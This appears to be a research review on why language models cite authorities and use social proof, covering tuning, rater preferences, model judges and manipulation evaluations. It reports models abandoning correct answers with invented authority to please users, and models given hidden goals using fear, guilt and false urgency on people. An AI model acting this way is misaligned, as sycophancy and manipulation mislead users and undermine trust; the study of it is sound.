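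*Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) found almost no difference between student debaters and a model in their use of authority, but both worked from the same source passages, which gave them little opportunity to differ. The researchers took 30 "evidence cards" that American college students had prepared on one debate topic. A card contains a passage from a published source, with the key points underlined, the words to read aloud highlighted and a short title that states the argument. The researchers gave the passages to a GPT-4 model (the paper calls it both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and had it make its own cards.

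| Feature | Students' cards | Model's cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an expert | 70% | 67% |
| Cites an organisation | 30% | 40% |
| Uses statistics | 17% | 17% |
| States widely accepted facts | 20% | 47% |
| Reasons from cause to effect | 97% | 37% |

The researchers expected the two groups to score alike on ethos because both worked from the same literature. The source passage largely determined which experts a card could cite. With only 30 cards per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. For organisations, the model led by 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 14 points behind to 34 points ahead, treating the two sets of cards as independent.

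In the last row of the table, the students reasoned more than the model, whereas on Reddit models reasoned more than people did. Trained debaters probably reason more carefully than the average commenter. The model also selected much less text to read aloud, about 24 words per card against the students' 67, and explaining a chain of causes takes more words than stating a fact.

### One style for every genre

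*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models generate fewer references than human authors do in scientific writing, and often remove references when asked to improve a human text. Academic writing is a harder test of whether models copy the habit, because academics cite sources so regularly that a model copying the genre should keep the references.

So models seem to add expert opinion to personal essays and remove references from scientific prose. One hypothesis would explain both. A tuned model may write partly in the genre that the prompt suggests and partly in a standard assistant style, whatever the prompt. If the standard style has weight w and authority rate a, and people's rate in the suggested genre is h, the model's rate is:

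wa + (1 − w)h

If the standard style had an invented weight of 0.6 and an authority rate of 50%, the model would raise a personal essay's rate from 10% to 34% and lower a scientific text's from 95% to 68%. Developers might also have trained models to avoid references because models often make them up, which would explain the result for scientific texts even if models had no standard style.

Another result from Abdulhai and colleagues fits the idea of a standard style. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after feedback from an expert. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in a general revision, and by 31% to 56% even when asked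 for minimal edits. The drafts were already first-person student essays, and the models moved away from that genre.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in essays on public questions. They compared 1,039 short essays by invited contributors to 195 New York Times debates with essays by five models on the same questions. They also used 448 longer responses from the magazine Boston Review. In their examples, people tend to support a point with a particular case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models tend to use general statements, including appeals to unnamed research such as "Research indicates that sex offenders have lower recidivism rates". Kim and colleagues did not count these appeals, so we can't tell whether models appealed to authority more often than people did or only less specifically.

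The researchers did measure variety. The imitation hypothesis predicts that a model that reproduces the frequencies in human text will also reproduce its variety. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers picked one representative argument for each model, which hides variation between its essays. Editors also presumably invited contributors who disagreed with each other. But a gap remained in the supporting points of essays with the same main argument, where 41.0% of people's points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

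A model that copies human text but favours the most probable wording could produce citations like "Research indicates". Suppose that of 100 human essays on a question, 60 each cite a different study, ten say "research shows" and 30 cite nothing. A faithful copy would use the vague phrase in one out of seven essays that cite anything. Now suppose that further training in effect squares the probability of each option and rescales, without any rater preferring the vague phrase. The vague phrase gets a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, and the 60 studies together get 60 × 0.01², or 0.006. The vague phrase then makes up about 63% of all citations.

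This mechanism is a guess, and some evidence counts against a simple version of it. Developers can make a model favour probable tokens without any training by lowering a setting called temperature. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, with 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. It found no systematic effect on style, but its measures were too broad to distinguish a vague citation from a precise one.

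### Base models compared with tuned ones

If the standard style comes from tuning, base models should not have it. The most detailed comparison is in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 12,000 English texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's next 500 words. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and a tuned version, as well as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

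The comparison used 66 features of grammar and style compiled by the linguist Douglas Biber. The base models used most of the important features at close to human rates, but the tuned models did not. Tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") two to five times as often as people do. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "deforestation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The larger Llama model was no closer to human style than the smaller one.

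Reinhart and colleagues conclude that these differences come from tuning and not simply from the choice of training texts. Their study design supports this conclusion better than most designs would, because the two models in each Llama pair share the same pretraining and each prompt sets a genre.

Their figures also allow a rough test of whether the model's word use could come from a mix of human genres, since a mix can't use a word at a higher rate than the genre that uses it most. If the six genres are about equal in size, no genre can use a word at more than six times the average rate, even if every occurrence is in that genre. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and in 23% of its texts, so no mix of these six genres could produce that result. A narrower source, such as publishers' blurbs, is still possible, but the model would have to imitate blurbs when asked to continue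 a news report.

None of this measures persuasion directly. A model could use too many participial clauses and still cite experts as often as people do. But dense, noun-heavy prose is typical of genres in which writers attribute their claims, so tuning may have moved models towards those genres and made them cite sources more often. Counting citations would be an easy way to test this hypothesis.

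Milička and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 16 models and a corpus of contemporary British English. They combined Biber's features into six scales, including one called "overt expression of persuasion". That scale is of limited use here because it reflects grammar such as infinitives, words like "must" and "should", and verbs like "propose". For example, "You must try this" would raise the score without citing anyone.

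The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. Its continuations differed from the human ones by about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The tuned version failed to match the human style on some texts. Its continuations of these texts all scored about 7.5 on the persuasion scale, which is on the persuasive side, almost regardless of the original's style. A model would produce this pattern if it relied almost entirely on a standard style.

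Another of their results supports the idea that the prompt determines which genre a model writes in. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction to continue the text, and again with the long set of standing instructions that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in 2023. With the long instructions, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one. Its training was the same both times, so a description of an assistant was apparently enough to change how it wrote.

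Differences in prompting complicate comparisons between base and tuned models. Base models continue a text without being told to, but Milička and colleagues had to give tuned models an instruction because they tended to treat the text as a problem to solve. Some of the measured effect of tuning could therefore come from the instruction.

Base models don't copy human text perfectly either. A simple classifier in Reinhart and colleagues' study distinguished the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, found that models used more numbers and symbols than human journalists, and suggested that this might be an effort to sound convincing. But as *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) points out, these were base models, which nobody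 had tuned to please or convince a reader. The extra numbers more likely come from the training text or from imperfect learning.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that newer, tuned models use a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older base models. This too is consistent with the models having a standard style, but the groups differ in age as well as tuning, so differences in their pretraining data could also be responsible.

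Milička and colleagues warn that recent base models may have learned partly from text written by other language models, so they prefer davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as a relatively clean example. Yet the newer Llama base model came closer to human style overall, so any such text in its training data did not have a large effect on these scales.

### Why tuning may only bring a habit out

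A difference that appears after tuning can still originate in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) shows this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The researchers scored each bias from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model errs as people do and a negative score means it errs in the opposite direction.

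Two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, scored close to zero on one measure of belief bias before tuning (0.04 and −0.03). After tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. From this comparison alone, the tuning data would appear to be the cause.

To test this, Itzhak and colleagues tuned each of the two base models on its own example conversations and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which vary training details such as the order of the examples, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared tuning data. So although the biases became visible during tuning, their overall pattern depended more on the base model.

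The same could be true of appeals to authority. A base model might learn from its corpus to cite experts, but do so only when the prompt resembles a news report. Tuning it on almost any example conversations might then lead it to answer every question that way.

This evidence is limited. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so an effect attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences. Choosing between options in a test is also unlike writing an essay. The experiment swapped example conversations and did not involve raters' preferences, so it can't measure how much preference tuning adds.

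### Experiments that would decide it

The most direct test would count how often the base and tuned versions of one model use each persuasive principle. OLMo is a good candidate because its developers have published its training data and methods. Both versions would answer the same questions in several settings, such as a news article, an encyclopedia entry, a forum thread and a bare request for advice. The base model would continue the opening of a page of each kind. The tuned model would write once from the same opening and once from an instruction, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of tuning.

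Coders would then label these answers and human texts from the same genres. The researchers would need about 385 answers from each version in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% in the share of answers that appeal to authority.

A useful test would plot the model's authority rate against the human rate for each genre. If the model copies the genre, the points will lie along the diagonal, with low rates for forums and high rates for news. The formula for a standard style gives a flatter line with slope 1 − w, which crosses the diagonal where the human rate equals a. If the base model's points lie on the diagonal and the tuned model's form a flatter line, tuning has weakened the influence of genre. If both models' points lie well above the diagonal in every genre, the extra authority has a source other than faithful imitation, perhaps model-written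 text in the corpus.

Researchers could then swap the example conversations between two base models, as Itzhak and colleagues did, and repeat the count. If the authority rate depends mostly on which conversations a model was trained on, they are the main source of the habit, but if it depends mostly on the base model, the main source is pretraining.

With more computing, researchers could remove a genre from the corpus and train again. Wettig and colleagues show that this is feasible at a small scale. They trained 512 very small models on different mixes of text in about 360 hours of computing on an advanced chip, and also trained models with a billion parameters on selected mixes. Topic and format were nearly independent in their corpus, so researchers could remove news, academic writing and knowledge articles while keeping roughly the same amount of text about health or politics. If imitation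 is the main cause, a model trained without these formats should appeal to authority less. Researchers would then give all the models the same tuning and count the appeals again to see whether tuning restores the habit.

Removing whole formats would also remove facts and careful reasoning, and losing either could change how a model argues. A cleaner version would keep every page and its claims but delete phrases such as "according to the health ministry". Small models may also behave differently from large ones, and Wettig and colleagues are unsure how well their results would transfer to other sizes.

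It may be easier to start with texts that already exist. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages, first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Texts from every stage covered the same ten political questions. The researchers measured how far these texts changed the opinions of 835 participants but did not count the persuasive principles in them. Coding the texts would show whether authority or social proof became more common from one stage to the next. It couldn't show the effects of the original tuning, because the researchers started with a model that Meta had already turned into an assistant.

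## Whether raters reward appeals to authority

Tuning changes a model's style, so it could also change how often the model cites experts. Preference tuning is the most likely stage for this, as it could turn even a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. It is less clear that raters do prefer appeals to authority. Nearly all the evidence concerns citations, and a rater may value a citation simply because it makes a claim easier to check.

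### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters read a question and two answers, then picked a point on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped pairs on which even these differed widely or cancelled out, which left 7,118 pairs.

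A reward model trained on such pairs gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

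Developers then tune the chat model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for differing from the original model:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the tuned model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two differ. A small β makes it cheap to move away from the original. The best possible tuned model, π*, has a simple form:

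π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substituting that into the quantity to maximise gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on the tuned model π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims for the same probabilities but trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

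Suppose 40% of a model's answers cite an expert, citing one adds 0.5 to the reward, β is 0.5, and the answers are otherwise alike. Tuning multiplies the weight of each answer that cites an expert by exp(0.5/0.5), or 2.72. The share of answers that cite an expert becomes 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or about 64%. The table gives results for other preferences and for a smaller β.

| Raters pick the answer that cites an expert | Reward for citing | Share after tuning, β = 0.5 | Share after tuning, β = 0.1 |
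|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 0.08 | 44% | 60% |
| 55% of the time | 0.20 | 50% | 83% |
| 62% of the time | 0.50 | 64% | 99% |

A preference that would be hard to notice in any one rater can therefore produce a model that cites experts in most of its answers. Wang and colleagues tried values of β between 0.0001 and 0.1 with one common algorithm, and at the low end the formula makes the model nearly certain to give the preferred kind of answer, however slight the preference. In practice, training stops well before that point. With another algorithm, their best model was saved after only 95 training steps. The formula shows the direction and limit of the change but doesn't predict what a real model will do.

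Tuning can also make citations more common when raters don't care about them. Suppose that a citation adds nothing to an answer's reward and that being long adds 0.5. If 70% of the answers with a citation are long, compared with 40% of the others, tuning at a β of 0.5 raises the share of answers with a citation from 40% to 47%. An increase in citations after tuning therefore wouldn't prove that raters had rewarded them.

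### Confidence and support in general comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what raters prefer, using data that Anthropic had published for training assistants. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or more concise. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the human choice from these features. It predicted correctly for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, almost as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. The data are old, but few later analyses cover so many features.

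No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but an effect of that size can matter a lot when β is low. If citing an expert raised the chance from 50% to 56%, a 40% share would rise under the formula to 52% at a β of 0.5 and to 88% at a β of 0.1.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices. In some versions of the analysis, a feature called "authoritative" predicted them even better, but it has little to do with Cialdini's principle. GPT-4's instructions defined authoritative answers as "written in confident, commanding, or forceful ways", which describes their tone, whether or not they cite an authority.

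The closest feature to an appeal to authority is "better supported", which covers answers that use references and citations as evidence. The analysis probably understates how much a citation helps an answer, because it estimates each feature's effect with all the others held equal, including truthfulness and persuasiveness. If a citation makes an answer look more truthful to both the rater and GPT-4, the analysis attributes the win to truthfulness.

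Wang and colleagues' raters wrote a short justification for each judgement, and a language model checked these texts for the features on Sharma and colleagues' list. Only 0.3% of the justifications mentioned how authoritative or assertive an answer was, while 13.3% mentioned how well supported it was and 63.7% mentioned how informative it was.

The raters' instructions may explain some of this. Raters were told to put following the user's request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The published guidelines don't mention citing sources. Raters were supposed to search the internet if unsure of a fact. They were also supposed to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, so a citation that added nothing would count slightly against an answer.

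But people don't always know or admit why they prefer something. Only 1.4% of the justifications mentioned agreement with the user or a match with the user's style, although agreement was one of the strongest predictors in Anthropic's data. The later raters may have been more careful, or people may rarely write that they chose an answer because it flatters the user, even when they did.

A feature that raters like doesn't always become more common after tuning. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2 and measured several forms of sycophancy, which is seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Some forms increased and others decreased. The researchers suggest that other features the preference model rewarded may also have affected the results. Similarly, even if raters like appeals to authority such as "according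 to the World Health Organization", tuning may remove them if raters like short answers more.

### Search users and researchers

More recent studies measure citations directly. Search Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 12,000 votes from the spring of 2025. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature and collected over 20,000 votes from researchers. Both teams added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model.

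| Feature | Search Arena users | SciArena researchers |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| More citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Each coefficient is the amount that a feature adds to r when one answer leads the other by one unit. It isn't a percentage. Miroyan and colleagues normalised the differences first, so a unit isn't one citation. With everything else equal, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%, and a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations raises it by almost as much.

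Search Arena's users seem to have rewarded the presence of a citation without checking whether it supported the claim. This is the best evidence so far that a citation can work as a mere cue, much as impressive credentials did for mock jurors who couldn't follow the testimony. But the analysis covers only about 800 conversations, and it relied on a language model to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the cited page. An answer that makes more claims will also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect how much the answer covers. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational.

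Users seem to have cared at least as much about whether a source fitted the question as about its standing. Answers did better if they cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community sites such as Substack, or social media such as TikTok, and worse if they cited Wikipedia. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or the wrong source for recent events. In one case, a user with a question about sports news preferred the answer that cited a news outlet's sports section.

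Researchers on SciArena behaved more as if they checked the citations. They favoured answers whose citations supported the text and marked down answers whose citations didn't, while the number of citations hardly mattered. They had the expertise to notice an irrelevant paper. Both models also received the same retrieved passages, so their answers differed mainly in how the models used those passages. The contrast with Search Arena is slightly less clear than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, and raters may have objected mostly to the contradictions.

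Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their diversity. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points if its citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's, but fell by 3.5 points if it had one standard deviation more citations.

Researchers may have disliked repeated citations rather than references as such, which would explain the fall. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers score 2 bits, and so do eight citations split evenly among the same four papers. When diversity stays the same, a higher count therefore largely means citing the same papers again. Zhao and colleagues' small positive coefficient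 for the same site probably differs because their analysis didn't separate new sources from repeated ones in this way.

A second dataset, ResearchQA, showed the same pattern with larger effects (up 11.7 points for diversity and down 6.5 for the count), but it had only 169 usable comparisons. Hou and colleagues searched widely for preference data with cited answers and found only these two suitable collections. We therefore know something about how researchers treat references in a literature review, but very little about how an ordinary rater treats a phrase like "doctors recommend" in an answer about back pain.

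### When a citation is evidence

Preferring answers that cite a source can be reasonable. Suppose 80% of a model's cited answers are correct, compared with 60% of the rest. A rater who can't check the facts will choose a correct answer more often by picking the cited one, even without opening the link.

Tuning can then make citations a weaker sign that an answer is correct. Suppose the tuned model adds a citation to half of the 60 uncited answers and changes nothing else. It now cites a source in 70 answers, of which 50, or 71%, are correct. The accuracy advantage of cited answers has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 11, and raters who keep preferring them push the model to add more citations. Sharma and colleagues give an example of a worthless citation. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user doubted this, it apologised and switched to India,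 "according to FAO data" (the FAO is the UN's food and agriculture agency).

Sources also improve answers even when readers can't see a citation. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site and hid the citations. Overall, the two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But users significantly preferred the search version when they wanted to look up a fact. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, models with search beat the version without it by 126 votes to 90. The questions and competing models differed between the sites, so comparing the results doesn't show how many votes were due to visible citations.

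Where people want citations fits the idea that they want to verify claims. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which of the two should have a citation. Medical sentences beat all seven other categories, with win rates from 57% against jargon to 76% against vague statements. Sentences with numbers won 61.9% of the time. A mistake in a medical claim could do harm, and an exact figure is easy to get wrong. Sentences that named a person won only 51.7% of the time.

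Most of the models Ando and Harada tested chose differently from people. Llama 70B chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "citation needed" 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. Every model chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, though GPT-5 and Claude came close. Ando and Harada take the result for tagged sentences as a sign that models learned Wikipedia's conventions from their training text, which would support the imitation hypothesis. But experienced editors may be good at spotting claims that need a source, and larger models may have become good at it too.

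Ando and Harada then trained five models on half of the human choices with DPO. Three of the models agreed with people 9% to 12% more than before, in relative terms, and the other two agreed slightly less. Preference tuning can change a model's judgement about which statements deserve a source. The experiment used forced choices between sentences, so it doesn't show that the models would cite more often or in better places in their own answers.

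### Nothing comparable for social proof

No preference study found for this report measures social proof. Sharma and colleagues' list, which Wang and colleagues reused for their raters' justifications, has no question about what other people think or do. It does include agreement with the user's beliefs, but that concerns only one person's opinion. The closest hint is that Search Arena's users liked answers that cited community sites. A Reddit thread can show what many people think, but the category also includes single-author blogs, and users may have wanted practical experience rather than a majority view.

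This is a serious gap, because social proof came first in the twelve-model study. If raters don't reward it, preference tuning probably didn't produce that result, unless social proof tends to accompany something they do reward, such as warmth.

A small study could fill this gap. Researchers could take a few hundred ordinary answers and make three copies of each, adding a true sentence about what most people do to the first, an expert's endorsement of the same advice to the second, and a neutral sentence of the same length to the third, to control for padding. Raters would then choose between these versions without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers would need about 780 comparisons for each pairing to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference rather than an even split. They could repeat the test with reward models at almost no cost.

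### Model judges and credibility

The raters in preference tuning can also be language models, so a tuned model may reflect preferences that no person has. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the models tested as judges on Zhao and colleagues' site, but it agreed with researchers on only 65.1% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of tests designed to isolate superficial features of answers.

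Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the SciArena pairs. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes for each standard deviation by which it leads the other answer.

| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
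| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models gave more weight to the variety of sources than researchers did. Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, also penalised extra citations by far the most. A chat model tuned on Skywork's judgements might well learn to cite more sources but repeat each one less often, which isn't what we would expect if reward models simply rewarded every mention of an authority.

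The judges couldn't open any of the sources, so they could assess the references only by their appearance. Hou and colleagues tested what the judges reacted to by altering the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Wrong publication years, or titles with their words shuffled, lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, which breaks the link to the right paper, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. Every judge also penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a paper can't have been published in the future. These effects come from a deliberate change, unlike the correlations in human votes. They show that the appearance of a reference list can sway a model judge, but not that the judge can distinguish a sound reference from a bad one.

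Chen and colleagues' study of ChangeMyView is relevant to credibility more broadly. They asked eight models to play the person who posted an opinion and decide whether a reply changed their mind. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and appeals to credibility (ethos) persuaded the models 65.9% of the time and the real posters 57.1% of the time. Purely emotional replies persuaded the models 24.3% of the time and the real posters 41.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to signals of credibility and too little to emotion.

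That conclusion may not carry over to model judges. In a second version of the task, which is closer to what a judge does, the models predicted as outside observers whether the reply would persuade the poster. They predicted success much less often, and their rate for the three-way combination fell by roughly 25 points, to well below the human rate. Ethos also included personal experience in this study, so some of the extra weight may have gone to stories rather than experts. Links to outside sources, which are closer to an appeal to authority, were associated with success about equally for people (an odds ratio of 1.16) and for models in the poster's role (1.11).

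The clearest evidence that models respond to expert labels comes from a different kind of task. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the supposed answers of one to nine friends, experts or other language models. The group was always unanimous but right only half the time, so its answer carried no information. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer after a group of nine had given it.

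| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends influenced the tested models about as much as nine language models did. Without any group, the tested models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. A unanimous group without credentials raised that error rate by only a few percentage points, while calling the group "experts" roughly tripled it.

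This is also the closest thing to a measurement of social proof in model judgements. Larger groups had more influence, but the effect was modest. In Bajaj and Tiganj's regression, the expert label adds 1.00 to the log-odds that a model follows the group. Going from one person to nine adds about a third as much (0.34), if their logarithms are natural and we ignore interactions.

A model that follows experts on yes-or-no questions won't necessarily prefer answers that quote them, but as a judge it might score "cardiologists agree that this is safe" too highly because it takes the endorsement as a sign that the claim is true. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that preference tuning could have taught models to defer to experts, although they didn't test this. Models could also have learned to do so in pretraining, because people who write about experts usually report them as being right. If a model that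 defers to experts judges answers for the next model's training, it could pass the tendency on even if no human rater ever favoured appeals to authority.

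## What developers' rules and persuasion training do

Raters who prefer answers with citations may teach a model to cite experts without anyone intending it. Developers also shape persuasion deliberately by writing rules for a model's conduct, and some researchers have trained models to be as persuasive as possible. Rules could leave authority and social proof as the most common techniques by forbidding others. Rewarding a model for persuading people could also favour these two techniques, but only if they work.

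### What a rule against manipulation would remove

Training text such as novels contains examples of manipulation, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that they are hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. A developer who doesn't want a model to manipulate people therefore has to discourage it later.

Written rules are one way to do that. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that it plays a crucial role in their training. It mostly gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The effect of any such document on persuasion depends on where it draws the line between influence and manipulation.

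*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), describes rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaving them free to think it over. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Most of Cialdini's principles can be used in either way, as the smoke alarm example shows.

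| Principle | Honest form | Manipulative form |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The fire service recommends a new alarm | An invented agency recommends one |
| Social proof | A real survey found that most homes have an alarm | "Your neighbours will think you're odd if you refuse" |
| Commitment and consistency | "You said you wanted a safer home" | "You'd be a hypocrite to back out now" |
| Reciprocity | A free test with no conditions | "After all my help, you owe me this" |
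| Scarcity | A discount that really ends on Friday | An invented deadline |

A chatbot can appeal honestly to authority, social proof or commitment in almost any conversation. It can appeal honestly to scarcity only when there is a real deadline, and to reciprocity only when it has something to give. A rule against manipulation would therefore remove most of its appeals to scarcity and reciprocity, but a much smaller share of the others.

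Such a rule could make a model appear to favour authority. Suppose coders find 100 persuasive devices in a model's answers: 25 appeals to authority, 20 to social proof, 25 to commitment, and 30 uses of false urgency, guilt or obligation. If a rule removes 27 of those 30, authority's share of the remaining 73 rises from 25% to 34%, although the model cites experts as often as before. Researchers could detect this by also reporting the percentage of answers that cite an expert, which would stay the same.

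This account has two difficulties. First, the situational explanation also predicts little scarcity or reciprocity in an essay on public policy, even if developers set no rule against them. Second, the definition could be read more strictly. Cialdini regards deference to experts as a mental shortcut, so a developer might decide that "doctors recommend it" exploits a reader who can't check the claim, even when doctors do recommend it.

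The twelve-model study offers some evidence against the account. Anthropic's models were the only ones for which scarcity was a main principle in emotional arguments. But those models date from 2024, before the current constitution, and the counts per company were small. The judges may also have marked warnings about a real loss as scarcity, and a rule against manipulation would allow such warnings.

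### How often models use manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulation in conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and people in Britain, the United States and India. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative cues. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of chatting.

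A model judge then checked the public policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity, and two ways of making people doubt themselves or their sources of information. The researchers also ran simulated conversations, including some in which the model only had to help the user decide.

| Model's instructions | Replies with a cue, real users | Replies with a cue, simulated users | Real users whose belief strengthened |
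|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% | 56% |
| Reach the goal without deception | 8.8% | 22.3% | 55% |
| Help the user decide | – | 1.9% | – |
| No model, information cards only | – | – | 47% |

The last column shows what percentage of the people who started out neutral or leaning towards the goal moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement. These percentages were calculated from the published counts.

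We would expect a rate as low as 1.9% if Gemini's training discouraged manipulation. But false urgency and guilt are also of little use when the model only has to help someone decide, so the low rate doesn't show that a rule caused it. When the model received a goal, the rate in simulated conversations rose to 22.3%, despite the instruction not to deceive. A few sentences of instruction could therefore largely undo any restraint the training had produced.

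The count is also more reliable for blatant cues than for subtle ones. The judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with two human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Because the rate is only 1.9%, mistaken labels could account for much of it.

Fear, guilt and maligning others were the most common cues with real users, whichever instructions the model had. Pressure to conform, the manipulative counterpart of social proof, was not among them. None of the eight cues is an appeal to authority, so a model could cite an expert in every reply and still score zero. One cue, doubt in one's environment, is nearly the opposite of such an appeal because it undermines trust in institutions and the news.

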